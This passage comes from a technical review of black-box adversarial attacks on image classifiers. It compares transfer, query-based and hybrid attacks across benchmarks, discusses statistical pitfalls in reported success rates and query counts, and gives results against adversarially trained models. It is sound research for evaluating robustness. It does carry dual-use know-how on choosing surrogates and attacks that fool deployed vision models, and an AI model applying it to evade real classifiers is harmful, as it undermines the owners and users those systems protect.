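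|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0 | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 4 | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 4 | 100% | 117 |

The first two rows match the results that Tashiro and colleagues published for targeted attacks on 300 images, with ResNet-50 as the target model and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The ranking of Square Attack and ODS-RGF depends heavily on the setting. In untargeted attacks with the same budget, ODS-RGF needed 78 queries on average even with surrogates, while Square Attack needed 60. With an L2 budget of 5, untargeted ODS-RGF needed 144 queries and Square Attack 647.

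Hybrid-Square's mean of 117 queries implies that it is mostly a transfer attack. Suppose an image that transfers needs one query and every other image needs 2,317, the average for Square Attack alone. About 95% of the images must then transfer to give a mean of 117. Starting the search from an example that almost fools the target would lower this share, but the images that don't transfer are probably harder than average, which would raise it.

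That share is suspiciously high for targeted attacks. In the same paper, one of the strongest transfer attacks reached only about 85% against DenseNet-201, even with a looser perturbation budget of 16/255. If 85% of the images had transferred here, the rest would have had to succeed after about 770 queries each, a third of what Square Attack needs by itself. The choice of surrogates might explain the gap. Suya and colleagues say that their setup follows Tashiro and colleagues, who used VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2 as surrogates and ResNet-50 as the target. But the appendix by Suya and colleagues lists DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 as the surrogates for all their attacks. If Hybrid-Square used these surrogates against ResNet-50, one of them shared the target's architecture and perhaps its exact weights. The paper doesn't make clear which list applies.

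So the figure of 117 deserves some caution, but the argument behind it doesn't depend on the exact number. An attacker with four surrogates can always try a transferred image first, which takes one query. A combined attack that skips this step, as ODS-RGF did in that comparison, misses a chance to succeed on the first query. MCG makes the first image with a different method, and its results support the same point. It cut the median query count of untargeted Square Attack to 1 on three of four ImageNet targets.

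A successful first query does not always mean that the surrogate is similar to the target. Square Attack uses no surrogate and starts from random noise. Suya and colleagues found that this noise alone, before any query feedback, fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images in untargeted attacks.

### Query feedback added to surrogates

In *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues compared eight attacks that use several surrogates and refine the result with queries, a comparison that *BlackboxBench* leaves out. The papers that introduced these attacks used very different numbers of surrogates: three for Subspace Attack, the hybrid attack of Suya and colleagues, and a newer attack called DSA; four for SimBA-ODS, GFCS and GAA; ten for DSWEA; and 20 for BASES. Comparing their published results would therefore confuse the quality of an attack with the number of surrogates it used.

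The benchmark covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, grouped into three scenarios. In the homogeneous scenario, the surrogates come from the target model's own family, and in the heterogeneous scenario, they come from other families. The third scenario keeps the homogeneous surrogates but replaces the targets with adversarially robust models. Brau and colleagues kept the query budgets consistent across scenarios.

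They describe each attack as two problems. The first is to find an adversarial image on the surrogates, given parameters such as the weight of each surrogate. The second is to adjust those parameters using the target model's outputs. One baseline, the "naive average", skips the adjustment and gives every surrogate the same weight. They also used transfer attacks that send no queries as baselines.

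The eight attacks did worse than the baselines in all three scenarios. The abstract of *TransferBench* reports "little to no" benefit from refinement, and the conference poster states that refinement never improved on the naive average. Queries were most useful when the attacker used them only to check whether an image had succeeded. An attacker who did this, and never changed the weights, did better than the attackers who refined.

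Using queries only to check for success can still produce a large apparent gain. Suppose an attacker generates five different images with equal weights, and each has a 60% chance of fooling the target model. At least one succeeds about 99% of the time if the chances are independent, but only 60% of the time if the images always succeed or fail together. Real candidates lie somewhere in between. A combined attack that climbs from 60% to 90% within five queries may therefore owe none of its gain to the scores, and checking this requires a control that retries without using them to choose images.

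The BASES results fit this account quite well. Its success rate and mean query count against DenseNet-121 imply that the images that failed at first needed only a little over four queries each on average. By the fifth query, BASES has adjusted two of its 20 weights. Two adjustments seem unlikely to reveal much about the target model, and it is more likely that a slightly different image was enough. That would also explain why Square Attack, which uses the target's scores but gets no new images from the surrogates, succeeded on far fewer of the same images.

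### When feedback has room to help

Query feedback does help some combined attacks, however. In the SWITCH experiments, a similar control that never switched sign failed far more often than the full attack, especially on TinyImageNet. Those attacks used a single surrogate and could run for thousands of queries.

These results can be reconciled with *TransferBench* if the value of feedback depends on both how well the surrogates match the target model and how many queries the attacker has. Feedback can only help on images where the surrogates' own candidates fail. There are few such images when the match is close and many when it is poor, but finding a candidate that succeeds on them requires a search, which uses queries. In the MCG experiments, untargeted Square Attack had a median of 64 queries against Inception-v3, so a budget of 50 would have ended more than half of those searches too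 early, and targeted searches take far more queries.

The GFCS ablation supports the claim about surrogates, since removing the score-guided fallback reduced successes far more with one surrogate than with four. The evidence about the query budget is less direct. The fallback used most of the queries in attacks that needed it, so a tight limit would remove much of its contribution.

In the heterogeneous scenario of *TransferBench*, the surrogates matched the target models poorly, which left many failures for feedback to correct, but refinement still didn't beat the naive average. A weak surrogate is evidently not enough to make feedback useful. The attacker also needs enough queries and a source of directions that can work where the surrogates fail. Reweighting cannot provide such directions if every surrogate lacks the same feature of the target model. A direct test would run the same attacks,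 with a retry control, on one poor surrogate and on several good ones, at query budgets from ten to 10,000.

Query feedback can also look more useful than it is when an attack spends too little computation on the surrogates. Transfer attacks usually run for a fixed number of steps, and Suya and colleagues found that the usual number is often too small. Running one targeted attack on DenseNet-201 for longer raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. The images had fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, so stopping at that point would have missed most of the gain. If a combined attack stops its surrogate stage early, it then uses queries to fix failures that more local computation would have prevented without using any queries.

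### How close the surrogate has to be

Success in *TransferBench* depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker had. Attacks transferred well from surrogates in the target's own family, but success rates fell sharply with surrogates from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that most of the gains reported in earlier papers come from similarity between the surrogates and the target rather than from the design of the attack. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, 2024) reports the same pattern for transfer attacks. Existing methods do well when convolutional surrogates attack a convolutional target, but their success drops significantly when the target is a vision transformer. It also drops when the attacker mixes both types of surrogate, so adding a transformer to the surrogates does not fully solve the problem.

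Many of the low query counts in the original papers come from closely related surrogate and target models, such as ResNet-152 and ResNet-50. An attacker facing an unknown system can't deliberately choose a similar surrogate, although a large and varied collection is more likely to include one.

Architecture family only roughly indicates how similar two models are. Zheng and colleagues measured transfer between 12 ImageNet models, three each from two convolutional families (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformer families (ViT and Swin), which gives 144 pairs of surrogate and target. Adversarial examples transferred to a noticeable degree within every family, but unevenly between families. Outside their own family, ResNets transferred best to ConvNeXts, as one would expect of two convolutional designs, but transfer was also high between ConvNeXts and Swin transformers, despite their different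 designs.

A better predictor of transfer was the similarity between the perturbations that fool each model. For each model, Zheng and colleagues estimated the distribution of such perturbations for a given clean image. They then measured the distance between two models' distributions, which they call the adversarial divergence. Pairs with a low divergence had high transfer rates. This is close to restating the result, since two models fooled by the same perturbations will naturally have similar distributions. The divergence is still useful in practice, because an attacker can compute it between surrogates without any queries and drop those that are near copies of others.

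The difficulty of attacking the newer architectures also depended on the attack. Most of the query-based attacks needed more queries per unit of success against ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16 than against ResNet-50 or VGG-19. But none of the architectures offered any protection when the surrogate was the target model itself. Zheng and colleagues infer that the outcome of a transfer attack depends heavily on how well the surrogate matches the target, and not on the target alone. The low success of MCG and CG-Attack against transformers in the tests by Song and colleagues could therefore be due to poorly matched surrogates as much as to more robust targets.

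Models can also differ in how they were trained to resist attack. In *TransferBench*, robust targets remained a problem even when the surrogates came from the target's architectural family. *BlackboxBench* partly explains this, since adversarial examples transferred better between models with the same training strategy, whether ordinary or adversarial. *RobustBlack* (2024) also finds that transfer depends significantly on whether the surrogate's robustness matches the target's. An attacker who knows or guesses that the target is robust could therefore try a robust surrogate.

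### Shared classes and training data

The models in these comparisons differ in architecture and robustness, but they were mostly trained on the same photographs. Zheng and colleagues held the training data fixed to isolate the effect of architecture. The comparisons therefore don't measure how much of the surrogate's value comes from the shared data.

Suya and colleagues sorted attacks by how much the attacker's data overlap with the target model's, treating a downloaded surrogate as equivalent to access to its training data. Under this classification, P-RGF, Subspace Attack, SWITCH, GFCS and BASES all assume complete overlap, with the same data distribution and the same classes. They found no attack designed for a large supply of data that only partly resembles the target's, which they consider the most relevant case in practice. They cite *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data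 and Class Overlap*, a 2021 paper by Richards and colleagues, as evidence that removing the overlap can severely reduce attack success.

Several combined attacks run into a basic difficulty when the surrogate and the target model have different classes. The loss gradient in GFCS needs the surrogate's scores for the target model's two leading classes. If the target model's leading class is "pneumonia" and the surrogate's classes are all animals and household objects, the surrogate has no such score. The attacker would have to choose a surrogate class to stand in for "pneumonia", or give up the loss gradient and use only random mixtures of class scores, which need no matching labels. The weighted losses in BASES also depend on matching labels.

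Random mixtures do keep much of their value when the surrogates have not seen the classes under attack. Tashiro and colleagues trained five small surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked images from other classes. They used a label-only attack, which starts from an image that already fools the target and shrinks the change as far as it can. After 10,000 queries per image, the median L2 size of the change was as follows:

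| Source of directions | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| Surrogates trained on 100 other classes | 0.98 | 8.39 |
| Surrogates trained on all of ImageNet | 0.57 | 3.76 |

The surrogates with the wrong classes provided most of the improvement, but their 100 classes were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes on which the target, a standard ResNet-50, had been trained. The MCG experiment with a CIFAR-10 surrogate and a CIFAR-100 target separates the classes more cleanly. The mean query count still fell by about half, although both datasets contain the same sort of tiny photographs of everyday things.

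Training a surrogate on the target's task seems to matter more than training it on the same images. The surrogates for Subspace Attack did well even though they shared no training images with the target model. But the attacker knew the target's classes and had labelled examples of them.

An attacker can meet that condition easily for ImageNet but less easily for a private classifier. For a medical image classifier, an example from Suya and colleagues, the closest large dataset available to the attacker might be ImageNet. The surrogate would then share neither the target's classes nor its kind of image, so the query counts reported for P-RGF, GFCS and BASES give very little indication of how many queries the attacker would need.

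## Why success rates stop near 100%, and what harder tests reveal

Query-only and combined attacks search in very different ways, yet almost all of them succeed on nearly every image when the classifier is undefended. Their similar success rates are therefore probably due to the target models and budgets they share.

### The ceiling belongs to the target model

If no image within the perturbation budget fools the target model, every attack fails, however many queries it uses. Whether such an image exists depends on the target model, the original image and the budget. The highest possible success rate is therefore the share of correctly classified images that have at least one adversarial example within the budget.

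Two accuracies determine this ceiling. Clean accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change within the budget. Then

ceiling = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 76% and a robust accuracy of 40%. Out of 100 images, it classifies 76 correctly, and 40 of those have no adversarial example within the budget. An attack can therefore succeed on at most 36 of the 76, or about 47%. An attack that succeeds on 45% of the correctly classified images has succeeded on 95% of those that can be attacked. It may be as thorough as an attack with 95% success on an undefended model, even though its reported success rate is much lower.

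The ceiling also depends on which images the experimenter counts. If the experimenter starts with all 100 images and counts as successes the 24 that the model already misclassifies, the ceiling for the same model is 60%.

Researchers usually estimate robust accuracy by running strong white-box attacks. These attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the estimate tends to be too high and the ceiling on attack success calculated from it too low. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, did better than the white-box attack PGD on several models. If the invented model's true robust accuracy were 36%, the ceiling would be 53%.

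The GFCS experiments on undefended networks show, without any estimate, that the highest possible success rate was exactly 100% for the images used. On each of the three target models, at least one of the attacks that Lord and colleagues ran succeeded on all 2,000 images. SimBA++ did so on VGG-16, P-RGF on ResNet-50, and ODS-RGF with four surrogates on Inception-v3. Every image therefore had an adversarial example within the L2 budget, including the 28 Inception-v3 images on which GFCS failed to find one.

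A success rate of 99.9% in this setting thus reflects both that the networks can be fooled on every image at this budget and that the attack managed to fool them on nearly every one. It does not indicate how often the attack would succeed on a model that can be fooled on fewer images.

### The floor under the query count

Query counts also have a lower limit. A successful attack needs at least one query, because the attacker has to send the adversarial image to the target model to learn that it works. Attacks that move step by step have a higher minimum. For example, SWITCH, by Ma and colleagues, needs at least five queries for an image that takes five steps.

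Even a perfect attack needs one query per image, and GFCS is already close to that minimum. Its median is 4 queries on ResNet-50 and 6 on VGG-16, so a perfect attack would use only three to five fewer on a typical image. BASES averages one to two queries in untargeted attacks, so a perfect attack would use at most one fewer. MCG's median is already 1 on most of its ImageNet targets and cannot improve there.

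Ratios can hide how few queries are left to save. Lowering the median from 6 queries to 3 halves it, as does lowering it from 6,000 to 3,000. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, about a quarter of a cent per query, the first saves less than one cent per image and the second about seven dollars. Small savings could still matter against a service that blocks suspicious users after a few queries, but the standard experiments don't include such a service.

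A very low query count can also depend on what the experimenter counts as a query. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, report an average of 178 queries and a 100% success rate against ResNet-50 for RLAB, an attack that uses no surrogate. Before each step, RLAB measures how distorting each small patch of the image would change the probability of the true class. A 224-by-224 image has 12,544 patches of two by two pixels. Sarkar and colleagues treat steps and queries as interchangeable and say the measurement takes little computing time because a graphics card can do it in parallel. But an attacker without a copy of the target model would presumably have to send the model an image for every patch measured, so a single step would take thousands of queries.

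### What 2,000 images can distinguish

When success rates are close to 100%, the ranking of attacks depends on a few images. On a test set of 2,000 images, an attack with a 99.90% success rate fails on two images, and one with a 99.95% success rate fails on one. An attack with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail on two of 2,000 images on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so another random sample could easily reverse the order.

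Against Inception-v3 with one surrogate, GFCS succeeded on 98.60% of images and ODS-RGF on 99.95%, a difference of 27 images. Both attacks ran on the same photographs, so only the images where one succeeded and the other failed help show which is more reliable. The rates imply either 27 such images, all favouring ODS-RGF, or 29, of which 28 favoured it. If the attacks were equally reliable, each of these images would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be below one in eight million in both cases. ODS-RGF was therefore more reliable on this target, although GFCS needed far fewer queries on a typical image.

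By the same reasoning, if one attack never fails, its rival must fail on at least six images before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the attacks were equally good, five disagreements would all go in the same direction 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. Six failures mean a success rate of 99.7% on 2,000 images, 99.4% on 1,000 and 94% on 100. An experiment with 100 images therefore cannot distinguish a perfect attack from one that succeeds on 95% of them.

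Testing on more images makes it easier to tell two attacks apart, but only slowly. An experimenter would need about 47,000 images to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, assuming the two attacks fail independently. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, and ResNet-50 classifies only about 38,000 of them correctly.

Medians also have sampling errors, and Lord and colleagues are among the few who report them. They used the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the images many times and recomputes the median each time. On ResNet-50 with one surrogate, GFCS had a median of 4 queries with a standard error of 0.4, and SimBA++ had a median of 5 with a standard error of 0.5. If we treat these medians as independent, they differ by about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that either method needs fewer queries. On Inception-v3, GFCS had a median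 of 18 with a standard error of 1.1, and LeBA had a median of 27 with a standard error of 3.1, so that difference is more likely to be real.

### Averages that leave out failures

As the SWITCH results showed, averaging query counts over only the images where an attack succeeds can make a better attack look worse. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 100 images, using 20 queries on each, and fails on the other ten. Attack B does the same on those 90 images but also succeeds on the other ten, using 970 queries on each. B is the better attack, but its average is 115 queries and A's is 20.

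*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) warns that this average "gives a false sense" of attacks with low success rates, and also reports an average over all images. For their L2 attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues instead recompute the statistics using only the images that every compared attack solved. The table shows how each choice affects the results for A and B.

| Statistic | A | B |
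|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 100% |
| Mean over successes | 20 | 115 |
| Mean over images that both solved | 20 | 20 |
| Median over all images | 20 | 20 |
| Mean over all images, with a limit of 1,000 queries | 118 | 115 |
| Mean over all images, with a limit of 10,000 queries | 1,018 | 115 |

Averaging only over images where both attacks succeed removes the bias, but it also leaves out the ten images on which B is better. Averaging over all images puts B ahead, by a margin that depends almost entirely on the query limit. With a limit of 1,000 queries the two attacks look equal, and with 10,000 A looks nine times worse.

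A curve of the success rate against the number of queries avoids the problem. It shows that both A and B reach 90% after 20 queries, and that only B reaches 100%, after 970. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* also reports the area under the curve, but this discards most of what the curve adds. With success measured as a fraction, the area up to the query limit equals the limit minus the mean number of queries over all images, so it gives the same information as that mean.

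The bias persists in recent work. Sarkar and colleagues leave failures out of every measure except the success rate. This doesn't affect the average query count for RLAB, which had no failures, but their comparison table also lists NES at 1,632 queries with an 82.7% success rate. If that average follows the same rule, it omits the hardest sixth of the images. The table also compares attacks with different distortion budgets. RLAB and LeBA average almost the same number of queries (178 and 178.7), but RLAB changed no image by more than 4.74 in L2 distance, while LeBA was allowed up to 16.37.

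### Smaller perturbation budgets

A smaller perturbation budget can lower the highest achievable success rate, and it makes the search harder even where that rate stays at 100%. Zheng and colleagues varied the L-infinity budget for the score-based attacks in their benchmark. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack on 100%. At 1/255, the best result was 31%, for MCG. Two query-only searches, Square Attack and Parsimonious Attack, reached 31% and 27%.

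The attacks have similar success rates at both ends of this range, so results at extreme budgets do little to show which attack is better. Zheng and colleagues report that MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack lead at every budget, but at 1/255 their lead over Square Attack had disappeared. The low success rates there could mean that few images can be fooled by such a small change, or that the attacks search poorly. A white-box attack at the same budget would help distinguish between these explanations. GoogLeNet's error on the panda photograph shows that a change of this size is enough for at least some images.

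The usual L2 budget is also generous. The common formula gives 12.3 for a 224-by-224 image, about four times the budget of 3 that Zheng and colleagues used in their main comparison. On a linear loss, an attack would need about 17 times as many random directions with the smaller budget.

Almost all attacks on standard models succeed nearly 100% of the time when the perturbation budget is large enough, which Suya and colleagues say leaves "limited room for improvement". When they halved the L-infinity budget for transfer attacks on Inception-v3, from 16/255 to 8/255, some success rates fell below 60%. These attacks were untargeted and used no query feedback, so the result does not show how far a combined attack's success rate would fall, but it does suggest that such an attack would have many more failed transfers to correct. The test used only 100 images, so a rate near 60% has a standard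 error of about five points, which is precise enough to establish the drop but not to rank attacks a few points apart.

Changing the perturbation budget can also change the ranking of attacks. Four of the transfer attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) try to make an image stop looking like its true class, instead of just raising the classification error. They did exceptionally well with a large budget, but with a small one their performance fell more than the other methods' did, so the winner of a single-budget test would have depended on the budget chosen. For example, an ordinary transfer attack got a dam classified as a "groyne", a closely related class, by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. The four specialised attacks could not disguise the dam at 0.01 but could at 0.04.

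### Fewer queries and particular wrong classes

Lowering the query budget reveals differences between attacks that reach the same success rate when given more queries. Almost all the score-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues ran against ResNet-50 eventually reached a high untargeted success rate. MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached it fastest, while AdvFlow, which has no surrogate, needed many queries. A table of success rates at 10,000 queries would show little of this difference. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* lowers the limit to 2,000 because "10,000 is a huge number in reality", and Song and colleagues lowered it to 100.

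Success rates differ more between methods when the attacks are targeted. Any image that reaches the chosen wrong class also counts as an untargeted success, so the highest achievable targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted one. Targeted adversarial examples are also harder to find. Zheng and colleagues targeted the class that the model ranked in the middle of its list. They raised the query limit to 100,000 because, with 10,000 queries, most of the attacks would not have produced even one adversarial example.

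Targeted tests are not always demanding, however. Cai and colleagues needed only about three queries on average with BASES, but their L-infinity budget was about twice the 0.03 that Zheng and colleagues allowed.

Attacks also succeed much less often when the target model returns less information per query. For targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report a 20% success rate for the best method that receives only labels, compared with nearly 100% for methods that receive all the scores.

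### Hard images and newer architectures

An average over 1,000 photographs combines images that the target model misclassifies after almost any change with images on which nearly every attack fails. Zheng and colleagues recorded how many queries each attack needed on each image, with ResNet-50 as the target. For some images, every attack either needed a great many queries or failed. Results also varied widely between images of the same class, even though averages over sets of 1,000 images were stable.

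They suspected that hard images lie far from the target model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. To check, they plotted two-dimensional slices of image space for hard, medium and easy images, coloured by the model's prediction. The easy images lay close to tangled boundaries between several classes, while the hard ones lay deep inside a single class's region. This supports the explanation, but each slice covers only two directions in a 150,528-dimensional space, and the nearest boundary could lie in a direction the slice doesn't show.

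Random search needs many more directions when an image requires a larger change. On a linear loss with a 299-by-299 image, it needs about 670 directions if a change along the exact gradient would succeed using a twentieth of the L2 budget, but about 67,000, far beyond the usual query limit, if that change would use half the budget. Even a crude search therefore has a high success rate on a test full of images that need only small changes, so it takes harder images to show whether an attack chooses better directions.

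Hard images do not necessarily lower the highest success rate an attack can reach. Zheng and colleagues compared NES with white-box PGD in targeted attacks on easy, medium and hard images. They concluded that PGD does better because it computes its direction exactly, while NES has to estimate it. Experimenters should select hard images with a method that is not part of the comparison. Otherwise the test is biased against the method used for selection, because the images are chosen by its failures.

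The shape of the class borders may also explain why most attacks needed more queries per success against ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16 than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. In the slices that Zheng and colleagues drew, the two newer networks had larger, more continuous class regions than the two older ones, whose regions were fragmented. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, because Inception-v3, from 2015, resisted some attacks, including Bandits and Parsimonious Attack, at least as well as the newer networks did. White-box attacks succeeded on both older and newer designs, so the newer architectures seem to increase the number of queries needed more than they lower the highest achievable success rate.

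This comparison divides the average number of queries by the success rate, but the average covers only successful attacks, and the division does not remove the resulting bias. In the earlier example, attack A would score 22 and attack B 115, although B is better. A network on which an attack succeeds only on the easy images can therefore look less resistant than it is, so the comparison may understate the advantage of the newer architectures.

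Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that attacks failed considerably more often on the small ones. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, because a smaller image has fewer pixel values to change. But shrinking a photograph also removes detail and can make the classifier behave in unfamiliar ways, so the extra failures may have other causes.

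### The case for easy tests

Easy tests are still useful for comparing attacks. With a shared set of target models and a fixed budget, researchers can run a new attack under the same conditions as older ones, and an attack that does badly there is unlikely to be worth testing under harder conditions. Easy tests also detect weak models with little effort. If an attacker can fool a classifier on almost every image within ten queries, the classifier is not robust, and its owner needs no further experiment to confirm this.

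Harder tests also require many queries, because an attack uses its full query limit on every image where it fails. In the example with a limit of 10,000, attack A uses 1,800 queries on its 90 successes and 100,000 on its ten failures. A targeted test with a limit of 100,000 would take at least 50 million queries per attack if the attack failed on half of 1,000 images.

Lord and colleagues have another reason to use the easy setting. Their finding is that the attack is easy, which they treat as evidence that the networks are similar. A harder test would add little to that argument.

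Suya and colleagues reply that very high success rates in easy settings reveal little about which attack will do better in hard ones, where attacks matter most. The transfer attacks whose ranking changed with the budget support this. Results are also less comparable than they seem when papers copy each other's figures. A successful attack shows that a model is weak, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was poor. Undefended models fail so reliably that the result of testing them is known in advance.

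Suya and colleagues recommend adding targeted attacks, small perturbation budgets and adversarially trained target models to the evaluation. An experimenter can keep the easy test as a first check and still follow this advice with a moderate amount of computation. This involves running the same attacks on the same images at three or four perturbation budgets and plotting success against queries for each. Budgets at which every attack succeeds take little computation, because few attacks reach the query limit. Runs with many failures take the most, but they also show which search is better if some attacks fail where others succeed.

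## Experiments against adversarially trained models

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to attack by training it on adversarial examples. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, call it the gold standard among defences that work during training. The model's owner looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over training images x of [ max over changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

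where y is the correct label of x and ε is the perturbation budget. For each batch of images, the inner step runs a white-box attack such as PGD to find the change that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The inner attack takes several gradient steps per batch, so training takes much longer than usual.

The loss in this formula is low only if the classifier is right everywhere within ε of a training image, so training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the images. New photographs may lie closer to a boundary, but fewer of them have one within the budget, which lowers the maximum success rate of any attack. The linear example from the first section suggests that adversarial training also favours small weights, because they reduce the combined effect of small changes to many pixels. The model then relies less on thousands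 of faint cues, some of which help it classify ordinary images.

Adversarial training also changes the direction of the gradient. Zheng and colleagues compared how strongly the gradients of standard and adversarially trained ("robust") models depend on different spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture. Standard models relied fairly evenly on most of the spectrum but little on some parts, such as the very lowest frequencies. Robust models relied mainly on those parts. A standard surrogate therefore tends to produce changes that have little effect on a robust target. With one common transfer attack, the best surrogate for a robust ResNet-50 was a robust ConvNeXt-B, not a standard ResNet-50.

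### Thirteen attacks at a budget of 4/255

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy tested 13 untargeted black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The robust targets came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks.

Nine of the 13 attacks were transfer attacks. Two used only queries to the target: Square Attack, with up to 1,000 queries per image, and SignFlip, which uses only labels. The other two, BASES and TREMBA, combined surrogates with queries. BASES used ten standard surrogates and up to 20 rounds of weight updates, and TREMBA used four standard surrogates and about 4,000 queries.

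On a ResNet-50, adversarial training cut the success rate of BASES from 81.08% to 2.83%, that of TREMBA from 89.56% to 3.56%, and that of Square Attack from 79.04% to 16.06%. The paper's best-known figure is for LGV, a transfer attack that retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate and collects many versions of it. LGV's success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020. The undefended model in that comparison was a ResNet-50 and the defended one was a ResNet-18, but the drop is about as steep when both are ResNet-50s, from 90.11% to below 3%.

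More computation barely helped. Running the inner attack of BASES for four times as many steps left its success rate on the robust ResNet-50 at 2.56%. Giving TREMBA four times as many search iterations raised its rate only to 5.24%.

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine robust models. The table gives success rates as percentages, with a dash where the paper shows the rate only in a chart.

| Robust target | AutoAttack | BASES | TREMBA | Square Attack |
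|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 2.36 | 4.06 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 2.83 | 3.56 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 2.35 | 3.22 | 15.09 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.76 | 1.55 | 1.54 | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 8.90 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 8.71 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 8.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 8.56 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L mixed with Swin-L | 25.48 | 4.77 | 2.94 | – |

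The query-only attack beat both combined attacks, BASES and TREMBA, by a factor of at least four on every target for which the table has comparable results. On undefended models, the combined attacks usually do better. With standard surrogates, BASES and TREMBA start from images that rarely affect a robust target, and their searches cannot move far from the perturbations derived from those surrogates.

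The four ConvNeXt and Swin models without mixing get their robustness from adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. Doubling their size made almost no difference to the black-box attacks. The model in the last row blends the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. Of the nine models, AutoAttack succeeded least often on this one, yet BASES succeeded on it almost four times as often as on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that BASES did better here because the standard network resembles the standard surrogates.

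### Weak attacks and strong defences

The AutoAttack column helps to show whether a success rate is low because the attack is weak or because few images have adversarial examples within the budget. Every image on which AutoAttack succeeds has such an example, so the ceiling, the highest success rate any attack could reach, is at least AutoAttack's rate. That rate agrees well with the ceiling formula based on robust and clean accuracy. For what appear to be the same three models, the clean accuracies that Zheng and colleagues list give ceilings of 45% for ResNet-50, 26% for Swin-B and 27% for ConvNeXt-B.

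Out of 100 photographs that the robust ResNet-50 classifies correctly, AutoAttack fools the model on 44. No attack in the experiment succeeds on the other 56, mostly because of the defence. Square Attack finds adversarial examples for 16 photographs, so it misses at least 28 that an attacker could exploit. BASES finds them for three and misses at least 41.

Almost every image is vulnerable on the undefended ResNet-50, since LGV alone fooled the model on 90%. Square Attack succeeded on 79%, so it found adversarial examples for roughly four-fifths of the vulnerable images. If it had done equally well on the robust model, it would have reached about 35%, but it reached 16%. The defence therefore protected more than half of the vulnerable images and made adversarial examples for the rest harder to find. The same calculation gives 36% for BASES, which reached 2.8%, so most of its drop came from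 failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

The results for BASES and TREMBA also don't generalize to all combined attacks, because neither has a fallback search. An attacker who ran Square Attack on the images where transfer failed, as in Hybrid-Square, should do about as well as Square Attack alone. So 16% is a fairer estimate than 3% for combined attacks with standard surrogates on the robust ResNet-50.

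AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a white-box attack adapted to its defence lowered this to 73.10%. The first-ranked model has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so at least 21% of the images it classifies correctly are vulnerable.

Low transfer rates alone are poor evidence of robustness. On the BlackboxBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, six transfer attacks succeeded on 56% to 74% of images against a standard WRN-28-10 and on just over 4% against a robust one. The same attacks succeeded on only 10% to 17% against PyramidNet272, which has no defence and could be resisting them entirely because it is a poor match for the surrogate.

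### Robust surrogates

An attacker can download robust models as easily as a defender can. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with robust surrogates. They used a WideResNet-101-2 for the single-surrogate attacks and added a Swin-B for the combined ones. Each table cell gives the success rate in per cent with standard surrogates, then with robust ones.

| Target | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|
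| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.08 → 17.94 | 89.56 → 67.54 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 4.06 → 10.58 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 1.16 → 12.02 | 1.47 → 4.94 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L mixed with Swin-L | 4.77 → 11.77 | 2.94 → 5.33 |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.26 → 12.55 | 1.25 → 4.40 |

Success against the robust targets rose by about 6.5 percentage points on average over all attacks (the paper gives both 6.49 and 6.42). On the Swin-L, BASES with robust surrogates reached 12.55%, nearly half of AutoAttack's 25.98%, compared with a twentieth before. It also exceeded Square Attack's 8.65%, probably with far fewer queries. On the ResNet-18, however, its success rate was less than a quarter of AutoAttack's and remained well below Square Attack's.

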